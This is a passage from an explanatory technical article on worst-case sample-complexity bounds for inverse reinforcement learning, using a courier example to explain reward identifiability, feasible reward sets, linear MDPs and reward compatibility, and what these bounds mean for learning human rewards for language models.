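# What worst-case inverse reinforcement learning bounds imply for learning human rewards at scale

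## Demonstrations, rewards and what a sample bound counts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which gives numerical scores to situations and actions, from the observed behaviour of an agent that presumably pursues that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the history of the inverse problem from Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller can recover the function it minimises, through economists' attempts in the 1970s to infer utility functions from observed decisions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its modern form.

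Learning rewards from demonstrations is appealing partly because people struggle to write their aims as a formula but can readily show the behaviour they think right (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Demonstrations take time and money, so theorists have worked out how many a learner needs. Many of the resulting bounds concern small problems whose states can be listed. Companies that train language models learn rewards from human data with very large neural networks, on problems whose states nobody could list, and it is not obvious that the bounds are relevant to them.

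### A courier with two roads

The theory describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choices in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For example, a courier who sets out from a depot every morning might face three states (the depot, the customer's door and a traffic jam) and two actions (the main road and the back street). The transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. From the depot, the main road leads to the customer with probability 0.8 and into the jam with probability 0.2, while the back street leads to each with probability 0.5. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one episode. Here H is 2, because the courier decides once at the depot and once in the next state before the day ends.

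The reward assigns a number to each pair of state and action, say 1 for any action at the customer's door and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the average total reward it collects. Taking the main road has value 0.8 and taking the back street has value 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the main road.

A demonstration is a record of the states the courier passed through on one such day and the action the courier took in each. In IRL, the observer has a set of these records, knows or estimates the transitions, and must infer the reward.

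### Why more demonstrations do not settle the reward

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is worth 0, so the main road is optimal, as is every other choice the courier could make. The zero reward, like any other constant reward, is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. Later work has used other selection rules. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes non-uniqueness as a long-standing difficulty, selects a reward by least squares. These rules return a single reward, but the demonstrations don't establish that it is the courier's own.

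Plausible rewards that also explain the demonstrations are a bigger problem than the zero reward. For example, a courier who hates jams and doesn't care about customers might have a reward of −1 in the jam and 0 elsewhere. This courier also prefers the main road, which is worth −0.2, to the back street, which is worth −0.5.

Real couriers do not always take the better road, and how often they take it gives information about their rewards. A common model is the soft-optimal expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/λ), where a larger λ means more random choices. With λ = 0.3, the customer-loving courier takes the main road on about 73% of mornings. This rules out the zero reward, which would produce an even split, but not the hatred of jams. The two roads differ in value by 0.3 for both couriers, so the jam-hating courier also takes the main road on about 73%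 of mornings, and more observations would not distinguish the two.

The difference comes out when the situation changes. Suppose the depot now allows a third action, waiting, which leaves the courier in place.

| Reward the courier pursues | Value of main road | Value of back street | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the customer's door | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 in the jam | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
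| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same λ, the first courier waits on about 5% of mornings and the second on about 59%. Someone who learned the wrong one of the two rewards from the old records would predict the old behaviour perfectly but the new behaviour badly.

Cao and colleagues show exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined when the expert is soft-optimal and the process has no final step. With three states and two actions, the reward has six entries. The policy gives three independent probabilities, one per state, which leaves one free number per state. The same paper also proves that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future, determine the reward up to a constant. The waiting option similarly helps determine the courier's reward.

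How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended application. For example, either reward will do for a machine courier on the same two roads. For use in other environments, the paper proves that if the reward may depend on the next state as well as the present one, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can take any average value wherever the new transitions differ from the old.

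Econometricians call this an identification problem, as distinct from a statistical one. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes this distinction from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who made it in 1949. Statistical problems come from the variability of finite samples and diminish as observations accumulate. Identification problems remain even when the full distribution of the data is known, and only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can ease them. The courier's 73% is subject to sampling error, typically about 4 percentage points after 100 mornings and less than half a point after 10,000. Whether the courier loves customers or hates jams is an identification problem, so observing more mornings does not help settle it.

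A sample bound concerns the first kind of error, so it needs a target that the data can determine. Metelli and colleagues target the whole set of rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, so they don't have to choose among them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) instead bounds the gap between the expert's behaviour and the imitator's, and the error in the reward's parameters, weighted so that directions the behaviour cannot reveal do not count. A small value of one of these three errors need not mean a small value of another.

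### Reading a bound

A sample bound nearly always guarantees that, after n samples, the error is at most ε (epsilon) with probability at least 1 − δ (delta). Here ε is the required accuracy, and δ allows for the chance that a finite sample is unrepresentative. The sample complexity is the smallest n that achieves this guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that an estimate of how often the courier takes the main road is within ε of the true frequency, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of mornings observed, n, reaches ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of at most 0.05 with probability 95%, that is 738 mornings. Tightening the error to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, because n grows with 1/ε². Cutting the risk of failure tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, raises it only from 738 to 1,199. Most of the IRL bounds also grow much faster with accuracy than with confidence.

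The figure of 738 is an upper bound, meaning that a known method succeeds with that many samples on every problem in some class, here every courier whatever their habits. A lower bound is a number of samples such that every method meeting the ε and δ requirement across the class needs at least that many on some problem. If the two bounds agree up to constants or logarithms, theorists know roughly how many samples the class requires, and no method can do much better across all of it. These bounds are called worst-case, or minimax, because the hardest problem in the class determines them.

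The clearest example of matching upper and lower bounds comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner receives the reward and looks for the best policy. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) bounds the number of steps needed for an even chance of finding an optimal policy in problems with deterministic transitions, A actions and T decisions per episode. The hard case is like a combination lock. Only one of the A^T action sequences earns a reward, and the learner can only find it by trying them, so it must try about half. With 3 actions and 10 decisions, some method needs at most 295,250 steps on any such problem, and every method needs at least 295,240 on some problem, so the two bounds differ by only one episode.

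A worst-case bound is a poor guide to any one member of the class it covers. Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of states for 155 benchmark environments, including Atari games, and ran PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on each. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of them. Earlier sample bounds did not correlate well with where PPO succeeded. A simple property of the environments was a better predictor: in 80 of those 95, it was optimal to choose each action as if all later moves would be random. Few benchmark games resemble combination locks, where only one exact sequence of actions earns the reward. These experiments used known rewards and no human demonstrations, so they do not show that IRL bounds fail in the same way, but they do show that a correct worst-case bound can predict practical results poorly.

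The courier example shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Estimating, to within 0.05 and with 95% probability, how often the courier takes the main road requires close to 400 mornings if the true rate is 50%, but 20 are enough if it is 99%. Theorists call bounds that reflect such differences instance-dependent. These bounds use features of the particular problem, such as how often each state comes up or how much worse the second-best action is. *Ask to Learn* (2026) notes that on favourable problems the resulting guarantees can be much smaller than worst-case rates. Metelli and colleagues describe their analysis of the IRL problem they study as worst-case and list a problem-dependent version among the open questions.

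An upper bound covers a project only if the project meets every assumption that defines the class of problems. A lower bound doesn't show that a particular project in the class needs that many samples, since the project may be one of the easier members. It applies to anyone who wants a guarantee for the whole class without using further structure.

### Comparisons, and text as a sequence of decisions

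People can also supply information about a reward without performing the task. In a comparison, a person looks at two trajectories, or two responses from a chatbot, and says which is better. The usual model treats the choice as noisy, with the person picking the better one more often when the gap in total reward is larger. Skalse and colleagues show that several rewards still fit the comparisons even when data are unlimited, though not always the same ones that fit demonstrations. For example, a courier's day that ends at the customer's door and one that ends in the jam differ in total reward by 1 under both of the rival rewards, so comparing them doesn't show which reward is right. Comparing a day of waiting with a day in the jam does, because the two days are equal under the reward for reaching the customer, while waiting is better under the penalty for the jam. This comparison is possible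 even if no one has ever chosen to wait.

Text generation by a language model can be described as a token decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate this with a prompt about the color of the sky, where the model adds "is", then "blue", and each addition produces one definite new state. The transitions are known and deterministic, so all the randomness lies in the model's choice of tokens, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes. The horizon is the maximum length of the response. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the token that ends the response earns the whole reward, and every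 earlier token earns zero.

Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process without a reward function, which developers have to build from data. In this setting, a demonstration is a response that a person wrote, and a comparison is a rater's preference between two responses to the same prompt.

The courier's ambiguity takes a simple form for writing. Because the transitions are deterministic, a soft-optimal writer produces each response to a prompt with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ). If one response is twice as likely as another, its reward is therefore higher by λ ln 2. Writing samples determine these differences between responses to the same prompt, but not the overall reward level for each prompt. This holds only if the writer is soft-optimal, and nothing guarantees that human writers are. It also requires estimating the probabilities, but with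 a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, and almost none of them will ever occur in the data.

A developer who plans to learn what people want from thousands of written answers or ratings may need to check several things to decide whether a published bound constrains the plan. The first is what the bound's ε measures, since recovering every compatible reward is a far larger task than reproducing good behaviour. A bound that grows with the number of states needs a substitute for that number before it can apply to text, such as the feature dimension d, the number of known features whose weighted sum is the reward. The proof may assume simulator access, meaning that the learner can sample the next state for any state and action it chooses, and may assume that the learner can also consult the expert there. It may assume that the demonstrators are optimal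 or soft-optimal, although the actual demonstrators are contractors who get tired. The trained model may also reach states that no demonstrator visited. If the plan relies on comparisons, a theorem about demonstrations may concern the wrong kind of data. Whatever the theorems imply, the developer can measure sample needs directly by training the actual network on increasing amounts of data and measuring the error.

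## Find out what the bound estimates: the tabular result

The central worst-case bound in IRL concerns tabular problems, where a table lists every state and action and nothing learned about one entry carries over to another. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues proved that every method needs, on some such problem, a number of samples of order

H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They also showed that a very simple method needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 decisions per episode, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 4 billion samples.

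Almost all of this figure comes from learning how the environment responds to each action, precisely enough for every reward the expert might have. It is therefore not the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward. In the same example, 1,000 questions to the expert can be enough.

### The set of rewards that fit

The bound concerns the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Metelli and colleagues let the reward vary between stages of the episode and limit each entry to between −1 and 1. A reward is in the set if, under that reward, no action has a positive advantage in any state at any stage. An action's advantage is the change in expected total reward if the expert takes that action once and then returns to the usual policy.

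An equivalent formula generates the members of the set directly. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derived it for problems without a final step, and the 2023 result uses a version for episodes of fixed length. At each stage,

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − G(s, a) · 1[the expert never plays a in s].

V(s) is the total reward the expert expects from state s onwards. E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the possible next states, so it depends on the transition probabilities, and it is zero at the final stage. G(s, a) is what the expert would lose by playing a in state s, and it cannot be negative. The last factor is 1 for actions the expert never plays and 0 for the others. Any V and G that keep the reward's entries between −1 and 1 give a feasible reward, and every feasible reward has this form.

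For a courier who always chooses the main road, the feasible set contains the reward of 1 at the customer's door and the reward of −1 in the jam, along with the zero reward and infinitely many others. With the first reward, V at the second stage is 1 at the door and 0 in the jam. With the second, it is 0 at the door and −1 in the jam. G for the back street is 0.3 in both cases.

V and G are free, so the only parts of the formula that have to come from data are the transition probabilities and the list of actions the expert never plays. These two parts determine the whole set.

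The feasible set depends on which actions the expert ever plays, not on how often. An optimal expert who sometimes takes the back street must find the two roads equally good. The soft-optimal courier takes the back street on 27% of mornings despite thinking it worse, so the feasible set for that policy would exclude both the customer-loving reward and the jam-hating one, the two rewards that could have produced the behaviour.

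### Measuring the error between two sets

A learner estimates the transitions and the expert's policy and puts them into the formula to get an estimated set of rewards. To measure the error in this set, Metelli and colleagues define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference in any single entry, over all states, actions and stages. They then compare the true and estimated sets by their Hausdorff distance. To compute it, they find the distance from each reward in the true set to the nearest reward in the estimated set and take the largest of these distances. They do the same from the estimated set to the true one and keep the larger result. Both directions are needed because an estimated set containing every possible reward would have zero error in the first direction.

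An error of at most 0.1 therefore means that every reward that explains the expert is within 0.1, in every entry, of some reward in the estimated set, and that every reward in the estimated set is equally close to some reward that explains the expert. This requirement is strict because it covers states that the expert would almost never enter and rewards that nobody would think plausible. For example, it covers a reward that favors sitting in traffic but adds a large bonus when the courier chooses the main road.

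The guarantee is weak in another respect, because even at zero error the set contains both the love of customers and the hatred of jams. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how a guarantee for the set relates to a guarantee for a single reward chosen from it.

The reason to learn a reward instead of copying the expert is to use it in other environments. Metelli and colleagues (2021) tested this on a grid of nine squares with an obstacle in the middle that bounced the agent back with probability 0.8. Copying the expert's actions worked well in that grid but got worse as the obstacle's probability moved away from 0.8, while a learned reward still led to an optimal policy. The theory behind the method relies on the strong assumption that every reward that fits the old environment also fits the new one. The courier's new option of waiting violates this assumption.

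To draw conclusions about behaviour, we also have to convert the error in the reward into a loss of total reward. If two rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, a policy that is optimal for one loses at most 2Hε of total reward under the other. With 10 decisions and ε = 0.1, the loss could reach 2 on a scale from −10 to 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 this way would require ε = 0.005, which multiplies the sample count by 400. The task may not require that many samples. Metelli and colleagues proved their lower bound only for the error in the reward's entries, and left lower bounds for the loss in value to future work.

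### Two sources of error

The central step in the theory bounds the error in the estimated set by the errors in the learner's estimates. For each state, action and stage h, the estimation error is the sum of two terms, multiplied by the number of stages left, H − h + 1. The first term is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever plays the action there, and 0 otherwise. The second is the total absolute difference between the true and estimated transition probabilities. If ρ is the largest estimation error over all states, actions and stages, the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which is at most 2ρ. This property, called Lipschitz continuity, means that a small error in the estimates can produce only a proportionately small error in the set.

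The proof starts with any reward in the true set, written in terms of V and G. It keeps V and G the same but puts the estimated transitions and the estimated list of unplayed actions into the formula, which gives a reward that fits the estimated problem. This reward differs from the original only where the learner has misjudged an action, by up to G, or has the transitions wrong, by the resulting error in the average of V. Each remaining stage can add to V and G, so both can grow in proportion to the number of stages left, which is why the errors are multiplied by H − h + 1. The new reward may fall slightly outside the range from −1 to 1, so the proof scales it down, which produces the 1 + ρ in the denominator.

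Suppose the learner estimates that the main road reaches the customer with probability 0.75, when the truth is 0.8. The probabilities of the door and the jam are each off by 0.05, for a total of 0.1, and two stages remain, so ρ is 0.2 and the theorem allows an error of up to 0.33. The customer-loving reward has no error, since the main road is still better at 0.75. The error affects rewards at the edge of the set. For example, if the courier earns 1 at the door but pays a toll of 0.3 on the main road, both roads are worth 0.5 and the main road is only just optimal. Under the wrong estimate, the main road is worth 0.45, so this reward drops out of the estimated set. The nearest reward still in the set differs from it by about 0.02, with a slightly lower toll and small penalties for the back street and the jam.

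The two parts of ρ behave differently as data accumulate. The part about the expert disappears only when every action is judged correctly, and a single misjudged action makes ρ at least 1, so the theorem can't guarantee an error below 1. If the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in a given state at a given stage, one question per state and stage removes this part completely. Metelli and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that when the expert's actions vary, seeing one of them in each state is enough to give every true reward a near counterpart in the estimated set. But giving every estimated reward a near counterpart among the true ones requires seeing all of the expert's actions in each state.

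The error from estimating transitions never disappears and shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, which gives the bound its 1/ε² factor. The lower bound assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so none of the billions of samples it counts are used to learn what the expert does.

### What remains when the transitions are known

If the learner knows the transitions and the expert is deterministic, S·H questions to the expert recover the feasible set exactly, where S is the number of states and H the number of stages, so the count does not depend on the required accuracy. With 100 states and 10 stages, that is 1,000 questions, or 100 if the expert behaves the same way at every stage.

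If the expert randomises among equally good actions, the learner has to wait for the rare ones to appear. Metelli and colleagues assume that the expert plays each chosen action with probability at least π_min, and prove that the learner then needs at least

SH · log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

questions on some problem. In the running example this is about 3,600 if the rarest action has probability 0.1 and about 37,000 if it has probability 0.01. The number grows without limit as π_min approaches zero, but ε does not appear in it, as long as ε is at most 1/2.

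Text generation falls into this category because the transitions of a token decision process are known, so the 1/ε² term vanishes. But the tabular theory still requires far more questions than anyone could ask, because the expert must answer at least one for every state, and every possible unfinished text is a state.

### Where each factor comes from

The lower bound is derived from two families of hard problems, and each factor in the formula comes from a specific feature of one of them. In both families, the agent waits for a random number of stages, up to about half the episode, and then moves to one of many states with equal probability. The expert always plays the same action, a₀.

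In the problems that produce the term with log(1/δ), each action leads to one of two final states, "plus" or "minus", where the agent stays until the episode ends. Every action leads to each with probability 1/2, except that one action, in one state at one stage, may lead to "plus" with probability 1/2 + ε′. The learner must determine whether this exception exists and where.

A tiny bias matters because the final states give reward at every remaining stage. If the reward is −1 per stage in "plus" and 1 per stage in "minus", and up to H stages remain, the biased action is worse than a₀ by up to about 2ε′H. A reward in the feasible set can therefore add a bonus of that size to the biased action and still leave a₀ optimal. Without the bias, the same bonus would make a₀ suboptimal, so the nearest reward that is feasible without the bias has to raise the entry for a₀ and lower the entry for the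 other action by ε′H each. The two feasible sets are thus about ε′H apart, and a learner who wants an error of ε must detect a bias of about 2ε/H.

Detecting a bias of that size takes a number of samples proportional to (H/ε)² · log(1/δ), much like testing whether a coin is fair. The learner must repeat the test for every state, action and stage, since the bias could be in any of them, which multiplies the number of samples by S·A·H. Two of the three powers of H come from the precision required, and the third comes from the number of stages. If the transitions are the same at every stage, the learner can pool samples across stages, and H³ falls to H².

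The additional S comes from problems with many possible next states. Here a₀ leads to each of about S/2 states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of these states slightly more likely, by a factor of 1 + ε′, and the other half slightly less likely. The learner must work out which states are in which half for each action, state and stage. The number of substantially different patterns grows exponentially with S, so identifying the right one takes information proportional to S. Each sample provides information of order ε′², so the number of samples per entry is proportional to S/ε′², a factor of S more than for a single coin.

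A learner with one fixed reward would need fewer samples, because it would only have to estimate the average of V over the next states, which doesn't require knowing each probability well. The Hausdorff distance covers all feasible rewards at once, including one that is −1 in exactly the states that an action makes more likely and 1 in the rest, so the learner needs the whole distribution. The 2021 analysis by Metelli and colleagues compared only one chosen reward from each set. When the old and new environments have the same discount factor γ, its upper bound is of order SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), with 1/(1 − γ) playing the role of the horizon. This bound has no second factor of S, and the analysis left open whether it is tight. A second factor of S does appear in reward-free exploration, where an agent explores an environment before it receives a reward and must be ready for any reward. *Inverse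 Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) reuses both families of hard problems for its own lower bound.

The method that matches the lower bound simply draws one sample from every combination of state, action and stage, updates its estimates, and repeats until its confidence intervals are narrow enough. On easier problems, a more selective method can do better. In a 2021 experiment on a chain of 6 states with 10 actions, a method that concentrated its samples where they were most informative needed less than half as many samples as uniform sampling to reach near-optimal performance.

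### Checking the 4 billion

A rough calculation from the hard problems gives the same order of magnitude as the formula. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, ε/H is 0.01, and estimating the courier's habits to within 0.01 took 18,445 mornings. Repeating this for all 4,000 combinations of state, action and stage takes 74 million samples, and the additional factor of 100 states brings the total to 7 billion, compared with 4.1 billion from the formula. The exact theorems include constants that the formula leaves out, and these change the number of samples considerably.

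| Quantity, for S = 100, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | Number |
|---|---|
| Formula without constants | 4.1 × 10⁹ samples |
| Lower bound with its published constants | 8.4 × 10⁵ samples |
| Guarantee for uniform sampling with its published constants | 3.5 × 10¹¹ samples |
| Known transitions and a deterministic expert | 1,000 questions to the expert |

In this example, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 400,000, even though they "match up to logarithms". Most of the gap comes from constants.

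The lower bound does not strictly apply here either. Metelli and colleagues state it for δ of at most 1/32 and a horizon of at least 12, and their proof of the part with the additional S assumes a horizon of at least 131. With H = 131 and δ = 0.03, which meet these conditions, the published constants give about 1.9 billion samples. But putting the same values into the last inequality before the final result in the proof gives only about 2 million, so the published constant seems to be too large by a factor of nearly a thousand. The dependence on S, A, H and ε is unaffected. The bound is therefore best used to see how the number of samples needed grows, for instance that it roughly quadruples when the number of states doubles, and not to get a count such as the 4 billion.

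That caution doesn't apply to the 1,000 questions, since each one settles the expert's action in one state at one stage. A computer can run billions of simulator queries if a simulator exists, but each question to the expert takes a person's time.

### Restricting the rewards can make things worse

In this theory, a smaller class of rewards can be harder to learn than a larger one, because the Lipschitz theorem depends on rewards being free to vary with the action. Suppose the courier's reward can depend only on the place, not on the road taken. The main road reaches the customer's door with probability 0.51 and the back street with probability 0.50, and the courier takes the main road. Any reward that explains this choice must value the door at least as highly as the jam.

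Now suppose the learner estimates the main road's probability at 0.49. By the same logic, the courier must value the jam at least as highly as the door. A reward of 1 at the door and −1 in the jam belongs to the true set, but the nearest reward in the estimated set gives both places 0, for an error of 1. The error stays at 1 however close the true and estimated probabilities are, as long as the estimate falls on the wrong side of 0.50. If the reward could also depend on the road, a bonus of 0.01 for the main road and a penalty of 0.01 for the back street would fix the mismatch.

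Metelli and colleagues found the same failure for rewards that must stay constant over time, and for rewards that must make the expert's action better than the others by a minimum margin. When a margin is required, the estimated set of rewards can even be empty. The failure comes from errors in the transitions, so it does not occur in this form for text.

Earlier bounds relied on assumptions that rule out this instability. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) sought a single reward that depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy optimal under the true transitions. They assumed that some reward, scaled so that its absolute entries sum to 1, makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least β in every state. With n states and k actions, their method then needs on the order of n²/β² · log(nk)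 samples. If the best available reward only ties the expert's action with another, β is zero and no finite number of samples is enough, because any estimation error can break the tie in either direction. For the courier with the nearly identical roads, β is at most about 0.01, so 1/β² is at least about 10,000.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that some problems of this type with only two actions require on the order of n log n samples. In their simulations with 7 states and 7 actions, five IRL methods found a suitable reward less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the predicted minimum. In both papers, the learner already knows the expert's policy and uses its samples to estimate transitions. So these bounds, like the later one, measure how many samples are needed to learn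 the environment.

### Three questions for any bound

These results all describe the "sample complexity of IRL", but they differ because they answer different questions. Comparing a bound with a budget for human data requires knowing which object the bound estimates, how it measures error, and what kind of query it assumes.

| Bound | Object estimated | Error measure | What the samples reveal | Order |
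|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio, 2019 (upper) | One reward that explains the expert | Whether the expert's policy is truly optimal under it | Transitions | n²/β² · log(nk) |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 (upper) | Feasible set, compared at one chosen reward from each side | Difference in optimal values in the new environment | Transitions, and the expert's action in each state | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
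| Komanduru and Honorio, 2021 (lower) | One reward out of a finite list | Whether the choice is right | Transitions | n log n |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 (both) | Whole feasible set | Hausdorff distance, largest entry | Transitions | H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S) |

A different answer to any of the three questions can change the bound by orders of magnitude. Comparing sets at one chosen reward removes a factor of S. If the transitions are known, the bound no longer depends on ε. If the learner can observe only whole episodes, it may never reach some states, so the largest-entry error must be replaced by an average over the states that policies visit. If the rewards and transitions have a linear structure, the feature dimension can replace the number of states, as in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), which keeps the Hausdorff distance but changes the class of problems.

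## Replace the count of states: what linear features buy

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different 100-token responses to a single prompt. There are about 10^465 partial responses, each of which is a state where, under the tabular theory, the expert must provide an answer.

Learning at this scale is only possible if what the learner finds out in one state carries over to others. The simplest such assumption is that rewards and transitions are weighted sums of d known features. Estimating the set of all feasible rewards still takes about one question per state under this assumption, but d replaces the number of states S when the goal is to check whether a particular reward fits the demonstrations.

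### Linear MDPs

In a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP, a known feature map φ describes each pair of state s and action a by a list of d numbers. At every stage h, the transition probabilities and the reward are weighted sums of these numbers:

p_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h.

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The learner knows φ but not the weights θ_h and μ_h. θ_h is a list of d numbers, and μ_h(s′) is another such list for each possible next state s′.

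The courier's problem is a linear MDP with d = 2. The main road can have features (0.8, 0.2) and the back street (0.5, 0.5), where μ is (1, 0) for the customer's door and (0, 1) for the jam. Any action at the door has features (1, 0), and any action in the jam has features (0, 1). At the second stage, θ = (1, 0) gives the reward that favors the customer's door, and θ = (0, −1) gives the one that penalizes the jam.

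If the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features, so is the average value of the next state. The total reward from taking an action and then following any fixed policy is therefore a weighted sum of the same d features. The learner can estimate d weights per stage from the states in its data and apply them to states it has never seen. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses the same property to learn from a fixed dataset when the number of states is arbitrarily large. A tabular problem is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA.

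### The feasible set still takes a question per state

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Filippo Lazzati, Mirco Mutti and Alberto Maria Metelli proved that, even with linear structure, learning the feasible reward set takes on the order of S queries to the expert, where S is the number of states. This holds even when the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it at any state.

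The proof uses one decision, two actions and one feature. Suppose the courier starts each day from one of a million depots, all equally likely, and chooses between a main road and a back street. The feature is 1 for the main road and 0 for the back street, so every allowed reward is θ for the main road and 0 for the back street. If the courier takes the main road from every depot, any θ from 0 to 1 explains the behaviour. If the courier takes the back street from just one depot and the main road from the rest, θ must be at most 0 to explain the first choice and at least 0 to explain the others, so only θ = 0 remains.

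The two feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart, and a learner who has not asked about every depot can't be sure which is right. Even a learner who is allowed to fail 5% of the time can skip only about 5% of the depots. This distance is less strict than the largest error in any entry, since it averages the difference between two rewards over the states that some policy visits. The one odd depot still matters despite the averaging because it changes the reward everywhere.

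The courier who makes one exception is an unusual expert. The only reward that fits makes both roads worth the same, so the courier has no reason for the pattern. If the learner could assume that the courier strictly prefers one road, one question would determine the sign of θ. Linear structure links rewards and transitions across states, but it doesn't restrict how an indifferent expert breaks ties, and the worst case includes such experts.

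Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli tried two further assumptions. The first, that an action has similar features in nearby states, does not help, because in the example the features are already identical at every depot. Under the second, that the expert chooses actions with similar features in nearby states, the learner can question the expert in a well-spaced set of states and copy each answer to the neighbours. This works, but it assumes that the expert's policy carries over from state to state, and the set may have to be enormous if different actions can have nearly identical features.

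*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extended the result to every measure of distance between sets of rewards, and to experts whose suboptimality lies in a known range.

### If the expert's policy is known

The picture changes if the learner already knows the expert's policy and the states it reaches. A number of episodes in the environment of order

H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ))

is then enough to estimate the feasible set, whatever the number of states. The method explores without any particular reward in mind, fits the transition weights by least squares, and keeps every linear reward under which the known policy would be optimal. It is a theoretical device, since nobody can list infinitely many rewards.

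With 10 decisions, 10 features, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 1.3 billion episodes. The proof also contains a term of order H⁶d^(9/2) · log⁴(1/δ)/ε, which the formula leaves out because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. For the same values, this term is about 25 trillion, or 20,000 times the formula's figure, and it stays larger until ε falls below about 0.000005. The result shows that the bound need not depend on S, but the formula can't be used to plan how many episodes to collect.

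### When only the zero reward fits

The odd depot illustrates a more general failure. An optimal expert's action must have the highest value in each state, and in a linear MDP one list of weights w determines the values in all states at a given stage. Each choice by the expert therefore requires the chosen action's features, weighted by w, to total at least as much as those of each rejected action. If only w = 0 meets all these requirements at every stage, the zero reward is the only feasible one.

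Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli illustrate this with two states, two actions and an expert who always plays the first action. If the single feature marks the first action in both states, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it marks the first action in one state and the second in the other, only θ = 0 is feasible, even though the expert's behaviour is the same.

Their general condition is too broad. It holds that only the zero reward fits if no plane separates the features of all chosen actions from those of all rejected actions, but the features only need to be compared within each state. For example, an expert might prefer a feature value of 1/3 to 0 in one state and 1 to 2/3 in another. No cut-off separates the chosen values from the rejected ones, yet a reward equal to the feature explains both choices.

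This failure is likely with human data, because thousands of people writing answers will make choices that conflict on any short list of features. In the depot example, one conflict was enough to eliminate every reward except zero.

### Score rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

The authors' remedy is to measure how badly a reward fits. They define the (non)compatibility of a reward r as

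C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest average total reward that any policy can collect under r, and J^E(r) is what the expert's policy collects. The score is the amount by which the expert would fall short if r were the true reward. The feasible rewards are those with a score of 0.

In their example, an expert who can choose a muffin, a cake or a bad soup always eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup. Another gives −1 to the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup. Neither is feasible, since neither makes the muffin the best choice, but the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 2. The score also stays small when exceptions are rare. If the courier makes one exception among a million equally likely depots, the reward with θ = 1 scores one millionth.

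A learner can then classify rewards by accepting r if its score is at most a threshold Δ. A threshold of 0 gives the feasible set, and larger thresholds give larger sets. If every estimated score is within ε of the true one, a threshold of ε accepts every feasible reward and accepts no reward whose true score is above 2ε.

### How CATY-IRL works

The CATY-IRL algorithm ("compatibility for IRL") does this using the demonstrations, without being given the transitions. It has no simulator, so it can only run episodes from the start state.

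1. It explores the environment with an existing method for reward-free exploration, without using the demonstrations.
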